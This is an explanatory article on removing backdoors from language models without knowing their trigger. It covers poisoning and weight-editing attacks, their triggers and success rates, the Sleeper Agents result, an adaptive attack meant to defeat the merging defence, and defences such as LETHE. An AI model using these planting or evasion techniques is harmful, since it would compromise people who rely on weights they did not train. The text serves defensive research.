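# Neutralising Backdoors in Language Models Without Knowing the Trigger: Information Conflict and Internal Consistency

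## Backdoors in language models and what it means to neutralise one

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains or edits into those weights so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase, a topic, a writing style or a combination of these. On every other input the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Backdoors matter most to people who use weights they did not train, such as those who downloaded a free model or paid a contractor to adapt one.

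A common test case uses the invented word "BadMagic" as the trigger. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (that is, trained further) Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat on material from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. They poisoned 500 of the instructions by inserting BadMagic at a random position and replacing the answer, with an insult such as "You are stupid!" in one version and a refusal to help in another. The model trained to insult did so on 65% of prompts containing the word, and the model trained to refuse did so on 94.5%. In *BackdoorLLM*, the benchmark from which these attacks come, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tested prompts without the word and found rates of 3.39% for the insult and 2.5% for the refusal.

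### How a backdoor gets in

Poisoning the data requires no special training method. Fine-tuning on the poisoned set minimises the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \log P(y \mid x;\theta)\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poison}}} \log P(y \mid x;\theta)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its answer in the dataset, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The expression treats poisoned pairs the same as clean ones. Training can lower both sums at once because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, so the model learns the attacker's answers for prompts with the trigger and good answers for the rest.

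Besides fine-tuning, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and the later stage in which developers train it on human ratings as points where a backdoor can enter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining text were enough to plant a trigger that made models produce gibberish, although 100 were not. This held at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. Pretraining had seemed hard to attack because it was assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the text.

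An attacker who holds the weights can also change them directly. The BadEdit attack needs about 15 examples to tie a rare token to a chosen output, and it alters only a few layers. Its strength varies a good deal between tests. On a sentiment task, Li and colleagues found that the edited Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's label on 60.69% of triggered inputs and 48.07% of untriggered ones, so the trigger made little difference. For Llama-2-7B, the triggered figure was 88.57% with one prompt format and 65.46% with another. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, report 100% for BadEdit on Llama-2 with the same dataset. They also found that the edited model labelled only 71.8% of clean movie reviews correctly, compared with 91.4% for a version they backdoored by poisoning.

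Most of the fine-tuning in this field, by attackers and defenders alike, uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, fixed and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. After training, adding $BA$ to $W_0$ gives an ordinary model of the original shape, which makes it possible to merge a LoRA-trained model with another one.

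### The attacks that researchers test against

Li and colleagues and Min and colleagues use five data-poisoning attacks:

- BadNets: the single word "BadMagic", anywhere in the prompt.
- VPI (virtual prompt injection): in its original form a topic, in these tests the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt.
- Sleeper: the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt.
- MTBA: any one of those three triggers.
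- CTBA: all three of them together, at separate places in the prompt.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, and the same group in its later *Lethe* paper also test VPI, and add seven more:

- CBA: two words in different parts of the prompt ("instantly" and "frankly" in the *Lethe* tests), both of which must be present.
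- DTBA: scenarios, such as a robbery, spread over several turns of a chat.
- AutoPoison: poisoned answers written by another language model, for instance to promote a brand.
- LWP: poisoned weights in the early layers, which later fine-tuning changes least.
- BadEdit: the direct edit described above.
- ROME: a published tool for rewriting a fact stored in a model, used here to tie the string "tq" to a label.
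- MEMIT: a similar tool that can rewrite thousands of facts at once, used in the same way.

The *Lethe* paper calls attacks that use topics, scenarios or styles "triggerless". A topic is still a trigger in the sense used here, although it isn't a fixed string that a defender could search for.

### What a repair should achieve

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, state the goal precisely. Write $\tau(x)$ for the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, $\theta$ for the backdoored weights, $\theta'$ for the repaired ones, and $p(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that a model assigns to all possible answers to $x$. A successful repair satisfies two conditions:

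$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Neutralising a backdoor means repairing the model so that it answers a triggered prompt as the old model answered the same prompt without the trigger, while its ordinary answers stay the same. The method that Kim and colleagues propose requires the defender to know the trigger already, but the goal does not depend on that knowledge.

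Both conditions compare the repaired model with the backdoored one, which is practical because the defender may have no clean original. They also require more than stopping the attack. Suppose a repaired BadMagic model responds to triggered prompts with gibberish or a polite refusal. It no longer insults the user, but it still fails the first condition, because the backdoored model would have answered the user's question if the trigger word had been absent.

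The definition fits triggers that are inserted strings better than triggers that are topics. Deleting "BadMagic" from a question leaves the question intact. But if the trigger is any discussion of a certain politician, the prompt has no version without it, and the sensible reading is that the model should answer as a model without the backdoor would.

Neutralising a backdoor differs from detection, which tries to find out whether a model has a backdoor, which training examples introduced it, or what its trigger is. Detection can make neutralising much easier, because a defender who has recovered the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts, pair them with good answers, and train the model on them to remove the backdoor directly. The defences discussed here have to work without knowing the trigger.

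Another approach is to filter inputs. The filters that Chen and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper include ONION and RAP. ONION measures how improbable each word makes the sentence and deletes the outliers. RAP inserts a word into the input and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they hardly change, it flags the input as suspicious, because backdoor training makes the response to a trigger unusually stable. Either filter can protect a user, but neither changes the model, so a trigger that gets past the filter can still activate the backdoor. A filter that looks for odd words is also poorly suited to catching a trigger made of ordinary ones, such as "Current year: 2024".

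Nobody can check the two conditions over all prompts, so researchers estimate them with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) stands in for the first condition:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour}}{\text{all triggered prompts tested}} \times 100\%$$

For a classifier, the target behaviour is a particular label. For code-injection attacks, which make a model insert the line `print("pwned!")` into its programs, testers check for that line. For harmful chat answers, the *Lethe* tests use another model, GPT-4o, as the judge. Clean accuracy, which some papers call CDA, is a proxy for the second condition. It is the share of trigger-free prompts that the model answers correctly or, in open conversation, acceptably according to a judging model. Min and colleagues instead use scores from 0 to 10 on a set of chat questions called MT-Bench.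 ASR is a looser measure than the condition it represents, because it doesn't capture what the model does in place of the target behaviour.

### Why fine-tuning on clean data is not enough

Training the model a little more on good examples is the obvious remedy, but it may not remove the backdoor. The clean examples do not contain the trigger, and the backdoored model already handles such prompts well, so the loss on them is small and training changes the weights only slightly. Those changes may not affect the link between the trigger and the target behaviour.

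The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write harmful code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoor could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better, according to the summary of the result in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor.

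Min and colleagues provide a plainer case. They trained Llama-2-13B to refuse when a prompt contained the trigger BadMagic, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.50%. After they fine-tuned the model on 100 clean examples, the ASR was still 85.28%. (The paper's text describes this as a rise, but its results table shows a small fall.) On the 7B model, the ASR rose slightly after the same fine-tuning, from 94.50% to 98.45%.

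Clean fine-tuning sometimes works. In the same experiments on the 13B model, it cut the VPI attack's success rate from 90.89% to 1.10%. On the 7B refusal model, Li and colleagues found that it reduced BadNets from 94.50% to 70.11%, whereas Min and colleagues found an increase. Results varied even more in *Lethe*, where fine-tuning Llama-2 left the two-word CBA attack at 100% on both classification datasets but reduced BadEdit to 8.7% on one and 4.6% on the other. It also brought LWP, an attack built to resist fine-tuning, below 4% on both.

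Clean pretraining also gives mixed results. Souly and colleagues gave a model a trigger that switched its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR started near 100% in every version and declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. A defender who does not know which attack was used cannot tell in advance whether clean training will remove it, and cannot measure the ASR afterwards without the trigger.

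### What the defender has to work with

Chen and colleagues describe their 2024 method as "trigger-agnostic", meaning that it assumes nothing about the trigger's size, type or location. The term applies only to the trigger, and every defence still requires the defender to have at least one resource, which may be the model's weights, some clean examples, a trusted copy of the base model (the pretrained model from which the backdoored one was fine-tuned), or a trusted reference model to consult while the suspect model runs.

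Access to the weights allows the defender to retrain the model and also to look inside it. A model of this kind turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector from the one before. The vector for token $t$ after layer $l$ is its hidden state, $H_t^{(l)}$, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last one. To compare two hidden states $a$ and $b$, researchers usually take their cosine similarity:

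$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high value between $H_t^{(l-1)}$ and $H_t^{(l)}$ means that layer $l$ changed the direction of the token's vector only slightly. One family of defences trains the model to keep this similarity high.

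The four families need different things:

| Defence | Model's weights | Clean examples | Trusted base model | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging in a clean model | Yes | Yes, under 10% of the training set | Yes | None |
| Adding evidence to prompts | No | No | No | Control of every prompt, and an outside language model or dictionary |
| Training for layer consistency | Yes | Yes, 100 in the main tests | No | None |
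| Planting and removing a known backdoor | Yes | Examples the defender constructs | No | A trigger and response of the defender's own choosing |

Unlike these methods, CleanGen, which often serves as a comparison in the tests, needs a reference model at run time. It generates text with the suspect model, compares each token's probability with the reference model's, and replaces tokens that look suspicious. The reference model can have a backdoor of its own, as long as it is a different one. But CleanGen does not change the suspect model's weights, and it adds computation to every query.

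The defender needs the least in the planted-backdoor setting described by Huang and colleagues. This defender receives only the finished weights, does not know the trigger, the response or how the attacker trained the model, and may use only self-made data. Merging requires the most, because the defender also needs a pretrained base model. The 2024 threat model lists only the received model and a small clean dataset, even though the method starts by fine-tuning a pretrained base model. The *Lethe* paper makes the requirement explicit by describing a user who owns a pretrained model, sends it out for fine-tuning and gets a backdoored version back.

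The assumption is reasonable for such a user if the attack happened at the contractor. It fails if someone poisoned the pretraining data, because then the base model has the backdoor too, and a "clean" model fine-tuned from it may well inherit it. It is unclear how likely that is, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic later training, and they call earlier findings on the question inconclusive.

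## Merging a clean model into the backdoored one

A defender who has a trusted base model can fine-tune it on a small amount of clean data and then average its weights with those of the backdoored model. Chen and colleagues proposed this in November 2024. They called the fine-tuned model a "conflict model" because they expected it to contradict what the backdoored model had learned. They published a revised defence, LETHE, at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It follows nearly the same steps, but they now call the conflict model a clean model and the mechanism "knowledge dilution". Both versions also add explanatory text to the user's prompts, which contributes much less than merging.

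### Training the clean model

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the base model and $\tilde\theta$ for those of the backdoored one. The defender sets aside a trusted sample $D_c$ of the original training data, usually 5–10% of it. For Emotion, a dataset of tweets labelled with one of six emotions, the default of 10% comes to 1,600 examples. The defender then trains LoRA matrices on these examples alone:

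$$\min_{A,B}\; -\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\,\theta_0, A, B)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Adding $BA$ to the base weights gives the clean model, $\hat\theta = \theta_0 + BA$. Because this is a complete set of weights, the defence can handle a backdoored model even if the attacker retrained every weight.

The training takes little compute. The code that Chen and colleagues released in December 2025 uses LoRA matrices of rank 64 and makes four passes over the data in batches of 128, so 1,600 examples need only about 50 updates. It also stores the fixed base weights at 4-bit precision to save memory.

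LoRA seems to be good enough for training the clean model. Chen and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning, using Llama-2 and the Emotion data. Against CBA, the attack with two trigger words, LoRA left an ASR of 3.1% and full fine-tuning left 4.8%. Against BadEdit, LoRA left 5.2% and full fine-tuning left 1.7%. The ASR fell further as they increased the share of clean data from 5% to 80%.

### Four ways to merge

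The 2024 paper uses linear merging by default:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = t\,\hat\theta + (1-t)\,\tilde\theta$$

The number $t$, between 0 and 1, is the clean model's share. It helps to rewrite this in terms of what each round of training changed. Let $\hat\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta_0$ be the change from the defender's training and $\tilde\Delta = \tilde\theta-\theta_0$ the change from the attacker's. Then

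$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + t\,\hat\Delta + (1-t)\,\tilde\Delta$$

Linear merging therefore scales all the weight changes from the attacker's training, useful and harmful alike, by $1-t$, and adds the changes from the defender's training scaled by $t$. The base weights stay the same for any value of $t$.

LETHE uses spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which treats each set of weights as a long vector and moves along an arc between the two:

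$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\tilde\theta + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat\theta$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. The arc makes a difference when the vectors point in very different directions. If two vectors of equal length are at right angles, their plain average is only 71% as long as either, whereas SLERP preserves the length. When the angle is small the difference disappears, because $\sin z \approx z$ for small $z$:

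$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\approx 1-t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\approx t$$

At an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and $t=\tfrac12$, both SLERP coefficients are 0.5006, compared with 0.5 for linear merging. The angle between two models fine-tuned from the same base should be small, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights little relative to their size. Common implementations of SLERP switch to the linear formula when the cosine of the angle exceeds 0.9995 (an angle below about 1.8 degrees). For the same $t$, SLERP and linear merging are therefore nearly the same operation here, so an explanation of one should also apply to the other.

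TIES merging keeps only the largest entries (the top $k$ per cent) in each of the two changes, $\hat\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$, and sets the rest to zero. If the two models would move a weight in opposite directions, the larger change decides the sign. TIES then averages the sizes, scales the result and adds it to the base weights. Passthrough stacks whole layers without averaging them, copying some from the clean model and some from the backdoored one. The resulting model can have more or fewer layers than either original.

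Chen and colleagues compared all four methods by the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and $1-\text{ASR}$. Linear merging and SLERP both scored 91.4, passthrough 91.0 and TIES 87.4. TIES did worst on BadEdit with the Emotion data, where it left an ASR of 22.5% and a clean accuracy of 52.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that its trimming step discards useful knowledge. They chose SLERP because linear merging gave unstable results across models, which is a little surprising given how similar the formulas are. The comparison is rough, since many of its figures for Llama-2 are identical to those the 2024 paper gives for the original Llama. Chen and colleagues also don't state $t$, only that they used the default settings of MergeKit, an open-source merging toolkit.

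### Why averaging could disable a backdoor

A toy example with invented numbers shows how merging might work. Suppose a classifier scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. In the backdoored model, the trigger adds 6 to the target answer's score, and the ordinary evidence in the prompt adds 4 to the right answer's score, so the model picks the target answer. In the clean model, which has learned the same task, the ordinary evidence also adds 4 to the right answer's score, but the trigger adds 0.

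If scores combine in the same proportions as weights, the merged model gives

$$\text{target: } 6(1-t)+0\cdot t = 6(1-t) \qquad\qquad \text{right answer: } 4(1-t)+4t = 4$$

The backdoor fails once $6(1-t)<4$, which happens when $t$ exceeds $\tfrac13$. With equal shares, the right answer wins by 4 to 3. Half of the trigger's effect remains, but the attack fails on this prompt because the classifier outputs only the highest-scoring label. That would explain how a moderate change to the weights could lower an ASR from 100% to a few per cent. Real prompts differ in how much evidence they contain, and on some of them the weakened trigger will still outweigh it.

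The example assumes, among other things, that scores are linear in the weights, which is only roughly true, and only for small changes. A network passes its input through many layers, so effects can multiply. If a backdoor needed altered weights in three successive layers, halving each alteration could leave an eighth of the effect, and merging would work better than in the example, though other interactions might make it work worse.

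The clean model must also be about as good at the task as the backdoored one. If it had less training and ordinary evidence added only 3, the right answer would score $4-t$ after merging, and the backdoor would survive until $t$ passed $\tfrac25$. The trigger's strength matters more. Even with an equally good clean model, a trigger that added 20 would win until $t$ passed $\tfrac45$, by which point the merged model is mostly the clean model. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which case applies.

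### What the tests found

The 2024 paper tests GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), and Llama and Llama-2 (7 billion each). The *Lethe* paper adds a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen2.5. Both papers use Emotion, SST-2 (movie reviews labelled positive or negative) and Chat-Backdoor (conversations), with the eight attacks introduced earlier. *Lethe* also tests code injection on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

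Chen and colleagues compared LETHE with eight other methods:

- Fine-tuning: further training on clean data.
- Fine-pruning: removes the 10% of channels in the last hidden layer that are least active, then fine-tunes.
- Wanda: sets half of the weights to zero, choosing those that contribute least to each output.
- Editing: uses ROME, the fact-rewriting tool, to overwrite an association in the model.
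- NAD: fine-tunes a copy on clean data, then trains the backdoored model to match the copy's attention patterns.
- BEEAR: searches for a shift in the hidden states that brings out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it.
- Speculative decoding: a way of speeding up generation with a helper model, used here as a defence.
- CleanGen: the run-time method described earlier, with LETHE's own clean model as its reference.

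These are some of the results for Llama-2, with ASR first and clean accuracy second:

| Attack and dataset | Before repair | Fine-tuning | LETHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, Emotion | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 93.1% | 3.1% / 93.0% |
| CBA, SST-2 | 100% / 91.4% | 100% / 94.1% | 6.6% / 93.9% |
| BadEdit, SST-2 | 100% / 71.8% | 4.6% / 88.7% | 1.6% / 82.0% |
| MEMIT, SST-2 | 100% / 70.4% | 0.0% / 90.1% | 1.3% / 70.6% |
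| LWP, Emotion | 76.1% / 87.4% | 0.3% / 94.2% | 2.0% / 92.7% |
| DTBA, chat | 38.0% / 95.0% | 18.5% / 96.0% | 8.0% / 94.0% |

LETHE's clearest advantage is against CBA, which fine-tuning did not weaken on Llama-2. Merging accounted for most of the reduction in ASR there, lowering it to 12.9% on Emotion without the added prompt text. Across models and datasets, Chen and colleagues report an average ASR of 2.03% for LETHE against the three model-editing attacks (BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT), compared with 9.09% for BEEAR. For attacks with several triggers or with scenarios as triggers, such as CBA and DTBA, the averages were 6.09% for LETHE and 30.37% for BEEAR, the best of the other methods.

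Fine-tuning does better than these averages might suggest. It left a lower ASR than LETHE in 10 of the 50 classification tests in *Lethe*, and a lower ASR than the earlier defence in 8 of the 40 tests in the 2024 paper. Most of the differences are a point or two, but some are larger. For example, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that merging left MEMIT's ASR at 9.3% on Llama-2 with SST-2, while fine-tuning reduced it to zero.

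The gap in clean accuracy is much wider. On models backdoored by editing, fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy than LETHE in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For ROME on Llama-2 with SST-2, fine-tuning reached 91.2% and LETHE 74.8%. This is probably because the edited models were poor at the task to begin with, at 68.2% in this case. Fine-tuning teaches them the task, while merging carries some of their weakness into the result. The definition of neutralising used here requires a repair only to preserve ordinary behaviour, which LETHE does, but a user would probably not be satisfied with 75% accuracy when fine-tuning gives 91%.

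Fine-tuning takes longer to train than LETHE. On Llama-2 with the Emotion data and CBA, Chen and colleagues measured training times of 227 minutes for fine-tuning, 174 for NAD and 34 for LETHE. For the chat attacks, LETHE took 19 to 23 minutes and fine-tuning took more than 150. BEEAR was about as quick as LETHE.

The hardest case was DTBA on DeepSeek-R1. The attack succeeded 75% of the time before any repair, and LETHE reduced this to 16%. CleanGen did better, reducing it to 11% and keeping clean accuracy at 91%, compared with 85% for LETHE. CleanGen used LETHE's clean model as its reference, so that model was evidently more useful in this case for checking the backdoored model's output than for merging with it. On the same model, AutoPoison succeeded only 5% of the time before any repair. LETHE reduced this to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 93% to 79%.

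In tests with CBA and the Emotion data, LETHE also lowered the ASR on two other Llama models, to 5.2% on Llama-2-13B and 1.7% on Llama-3-8B. Clean accuracy on Llama-3-8B fell from 93.9% to 90.7%. Applying LETHE to a model with no backdoor changed accuracy by less than one point in two tests. This matters because defenders often don't know whether a model has a backdoor.

### What the control experiments show

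Model merging is usually used to combine skills, so it is odd that here it keeps one ability and removes another. Chen and colleagues investigated this in 2024 with two control experiments on the Emotion data, which they compared with their ordinary procedure. In that procedure, a model trained on all the clean data plus some poisoned examples had an ASR of 72% and a clean accuracy of 93%. Merging it with a model trained on 10% of the clean data reduced the ASR to 8% and the clean accuracy to 92%.

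One experiment merged a model trained only on clean data with a model trained only on poisoned data. The merged model had a clean accuracy of 92% and an attack success rate of 83%. The backdoor remained even though the clean model was trained on ten times as much clean data as in the ordinary procedure.

The toy example explains this. In the ordinary procedure, both models can do the task, so ordinary evidence keeps its full score of 4 while the trigger falls to 3. Here, each ability is in only one of the models, so merging in equal shares halves both scores. The trigger falls from 6 to 3 and ordinary evidence from 4 to 2, so the target answer wins. Without the trigger, the right answer can still win with a score of 2. A clean partner is therefore not enough by itself, and merging suppresses the backdoor when both models have the competing ability.

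This has a practical consequence that the papers do not test. Suppose a contractor's model has learned two tasks, and the defender has clean examples of only one. On the other task, merging may weaken the trigger and the ordinary skill together and leave the attack working, unless the base model was already good at that task. In the classification tests, the clean examples always come from the task the attacker targeted, which favours the defence.

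In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues swapped the roles of clean and poisoned data. They started with a model trained on all the poisoned data and 10% of the clean data, which had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93%. They merged it with a model trained only on poisoned examples, which gave the target answer on every triggered prompt and got every clean prompt wrong. The merged model's ASR stayed at 100%, and its clean accuracy fell to 0%.

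They conclude that their method can identify and remove hidden abilities, whether these belong to the main task or to a backdoor. "Identify" seems too strong, because nothing in the merging formula distinguishes a backdoor from a useful skill. Merging shifts the result towards whatever the added model does, and in the ordinary procedure the added model behaves correctly because the defender chose its training data. The same experiment also shows that merging can destroy a legitimate ability. Adding up the models' scores can explain the collapse in clean accuracy if the poisoned model pushes every prompt towards the target answer. But this explanation requires some freedom in choosing the numbers, because both experiments used a model trained only on poisoned data and clean accuracy collapsed in only one.

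In the same experiments, the merged model did slightly worse on both measures than the small clean model did on its own, which may be the most awkward result for the method. The clean model had an ASR of 6% and a clean accuracy of 93%, compared with 8% and 92% for the merged model. (Even a clean model has an ASR above zero here, presumably because it sometimes chooses the attacker's label by mistake.) On this task, the defender would have done at least as well by deleting the contractor's model and using the clean one.

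Merging makes sense when the backdoored model contains valuable knowledge that the clean sample cannot teach. That might be true of a model trained on a large private dataset, or of a chat model with broad abilities. But on Emotion, 1,600 examples were enough to learn the task, so the test cannot show that merging preserves knowledge the defender would otherwise lose. The main result tables in both papers omit the clean model's scores, so readers cannot make the same check for the chat attacks.

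### From "conflict" to "dilution"

The 2024 paper takes its idea of conflict from research on factual memory. In its example, a model that has stored "Steve Jobs founded Apple" and "iPhone was introduced by Apple" may infer that Jobs created the iPhone. Changing the first fact to "Steve Jobs founded Microsoft" makes the stored facts conflict, and the model's answer becomes uncertain. Chen and colleagues hoped to disrupt a backdoor in the same way.

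The analogy is weak. To contradict a backdoor in this sense, the clean model would have to contain information about the trigger, such as that "instantly" and "frankly" do not imply joy. Its training data never pairs those words with a correction, because the defender doesn't know the trigger. The two models mostly agree on prompts without a trigger, and they differ on triggered prompts only because the clean model hasn't learned a response to the trigger. In *Review of: "Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models"*, Gaolei Li (2024) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University complained that the paper does not make clear how information conflicts mitigate backdoors. Li also thought that training a small clean model and merging it was too simple to be much of a contribution.

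The control experiments don't support the idea that conflict disables backdoors either. The outputs of a purely clean model and a purely poisoned one conflict about as sharply as two models' outputs can, yet the backdoor still worked 83% of the time after the two were merged. If conflict disabled backdoors, that merge should have been one of the most effective.

In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues define knowledge dilution as adding benign information to "wash out" the influence of the backdoor. They now describe a backdoor as a shortcut from trigger to target answer, and merging as a way to reduce that shortcut's share of the weights, though the captions of the paper's two algorithms still refer to "information conflict". The new claim is more modest and fits the formulas better. It no longer requires the clean model to know anything that contradicts the backdoor, and it implies that some of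 the backdoor remains after merging. It also implies that the outcome depends on how strong the trigger is, how large a share the clean model gets, and how much of the useful skill the two models have in common. Dilution alone does not explain why the useful skill isn't diluted too, which also depends on both models having it.

Dilution also explains earlier work on merging better than conflict does. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes merging a backdoored model with other models of the same kind, and finds that this can work even when the other models are not entirely secure. Across four models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, it reports an average reduction of 75% in attack success rate. A model with a different backdoor is not a reliable source of contradicting evidence, but it is unlikely to respond to this trigger, which is all dilution requires. Chen and colleagues object that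 a defender may not be able to find several models with the same architecture and task. Training a clean model removes the need to find them.

The most direct test of dilution would be to vary $t$ and measure the ASR at each value. The toy example predicts a sharp drop around a threshold on any one prompt, and a more gradual decline over many prompts with different amounts of evidence. Neither paper by Chen and colleagues reports this test. Both papers vary the amount of clean training data, which is related but changes the clean model itself as well as its influence on the merged model.

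### When the assumptions fail

The defence depends heavily on a trusted base model because merging does not dilute a backdoor already in the base weights. In the rewritten merging formula, $\theta_0$ has a coefficient of 1 for every value of $t$. If the base model in the toy example were backdoored, the trigger would add 6 in both models and still add 6 after merging, unless the defender's brief training happened to remove the backdoor. None of the experiments covers this case.

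The defender also needs clean data. Users who outsource training normally keep a copy of their dataset, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it might contain poisoned examples if it came from mixed sources or passed through someone else's scripts. As a substitute, they gave GPT-5 five hand-picked examples and had it write 1,600 new ones in the style of the Emotion dataset. LETHE reduced CBA on Llama-2 from 100% to 6.7% with the synthetic data, compared with 3.1% with the real data.

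Chen and colleagues call the two results comparable. That is fair for the ASR, but clean accuracy was 86.2% with the synthetic examples and 92.9% with the real ones, so the model repaired with synthetic examples made almost twice as many mistakes on ordinary tweets. It was also less accurate than before the repair, when the model scored 91.3%. The experiment shows that synthetic data can serve in an emergency, at least for a simple labelling task that another language model handles well. It does not test what happens when the defender unknowingly trains on partly poisoned real data. The clean model could then learn the trigger too, and merging would preserve the backdoor because both models would have it.

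An attacker might also prepare for the merge. Chen and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on CBA with the Emotion data, in which the attacker also trains a clean model and subtracts its influence from the backdoored model before handing it over. This is meant to cancel in advance some of what the defender's clean model will add. After merging, 15.3% of triggered prompts on Llama-2 still produced the target label, and clean accuracy was 89.3%. An earlier version of *Lethe*, from August 2025, reports a remaining ASR for all five models, ranging from 8.6% (Llama) to 15.3% (Llama-2).

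It is hard to say how much the attacker gained. The 15.3% is about five times the 3.1% that LETHE left after the ordinary attack on Llama-2. But the 2024 paper had already reported the same 15.3% for the earlier defence, which left 11.3% after the ordinary attack, and by that comparison the attacker gained only four points. The subtraction can also weaken the attack before any defence is applied. It lowered the ASR from 99.7% to 70.7% on Llama, though it raised the ASR from 74.9% to 96.4% on GPT2-XL.

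Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that LETHE is robust to adaptive attacks. The results show that one fairly simple countermeasure fails to restore the backdoor, but they cover only one kind of attack on one classification dataset. The subtraction also acts on the clean model's contribution and leaves the trigger's strength unchanged. In the toy example, trigger strength determines how much merging a defender needs, and neither paper tests an attacker who tries to strengthen the trigger.

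## Adding evidence to the prompt

In addition to merging, Chen and colleagues proposed adding a few sentences, which they call evidence, to every prompt. This part of the defence does not change the model's weights. The idea comes from research on what a model does when its prompt contradicts something it has memorised.

### When a prompt contradicts memory

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked eight language models factual questions and recorded each answer and the background the model gave to support it. They then chose a different answer to each question and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage arguing for it. For example, if a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the passage might argue for Jeff Dean. They dropped questions on which the model changed its answer after rereading only its own background text, since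 that suggested its memory of the answer was weak.

Their main measure is the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here $f_m$ counts the times a model keeps its memorised answer, and $f_c$ counts the times it switches to the new one. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works, Llama2-7B kept its memorised answer only 2.6% of the time, and GPT-4 8.9%, when the prompt contained two passages supporting the new answer and none supporting the old one.

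The passages had to be coherent to override the models' memories reliably. When Xie and colleagues only swapped names, so that a sentence called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, the models often ignored the text and answered from memory. The models also favoured their memories when the prompt supported both answers. With one passage for each answer, Llama2-7B's ratio rose to 58.4%.

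Chen and colleagues hoped to treat a backdoor as another memory that a prompt could override. The idea has some basis, since two of the attacks they test, ROME and MEMIT, plant the backdoor with tools made for editing facts.

But the comparison is imperfect because a passage about Jeff Dean addresses the question the model has to answer. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't contradict the backdoor that directly, and can only supply reasons for a better answer. A triggered prompt usually contains plenty of those already. In the tests of CBA, the attack with two trigger words, the backdoored model labels a tweet "joy" even if the tweet is plainly about despair. Training taught the model to ignore the text's content whenever both trigger words were present, so adding more content of the same kind may not help.

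In their later paper, Chen and colleagues are more careful about the borrowed finding, saying that its effectiveness against backdoors had not yet been established.

### The 2024 version

The earlier defence has two ways of producing evidence. In the first, the backdoored model $M_{\tilde\theta}$ receives the prompt $x$ and gives an answer $A$ with supporting evidence $E$. An outside model $M_e$, in practice GPT-3.5, then rewrites the evidence so that it contradicts the original:

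$$A, E = M_{\tilde\theta}(x), \qquad \tilde E = M_e(E)$$

The backdoored model then answers again, this time with $\tilde E$ added to the prompt.

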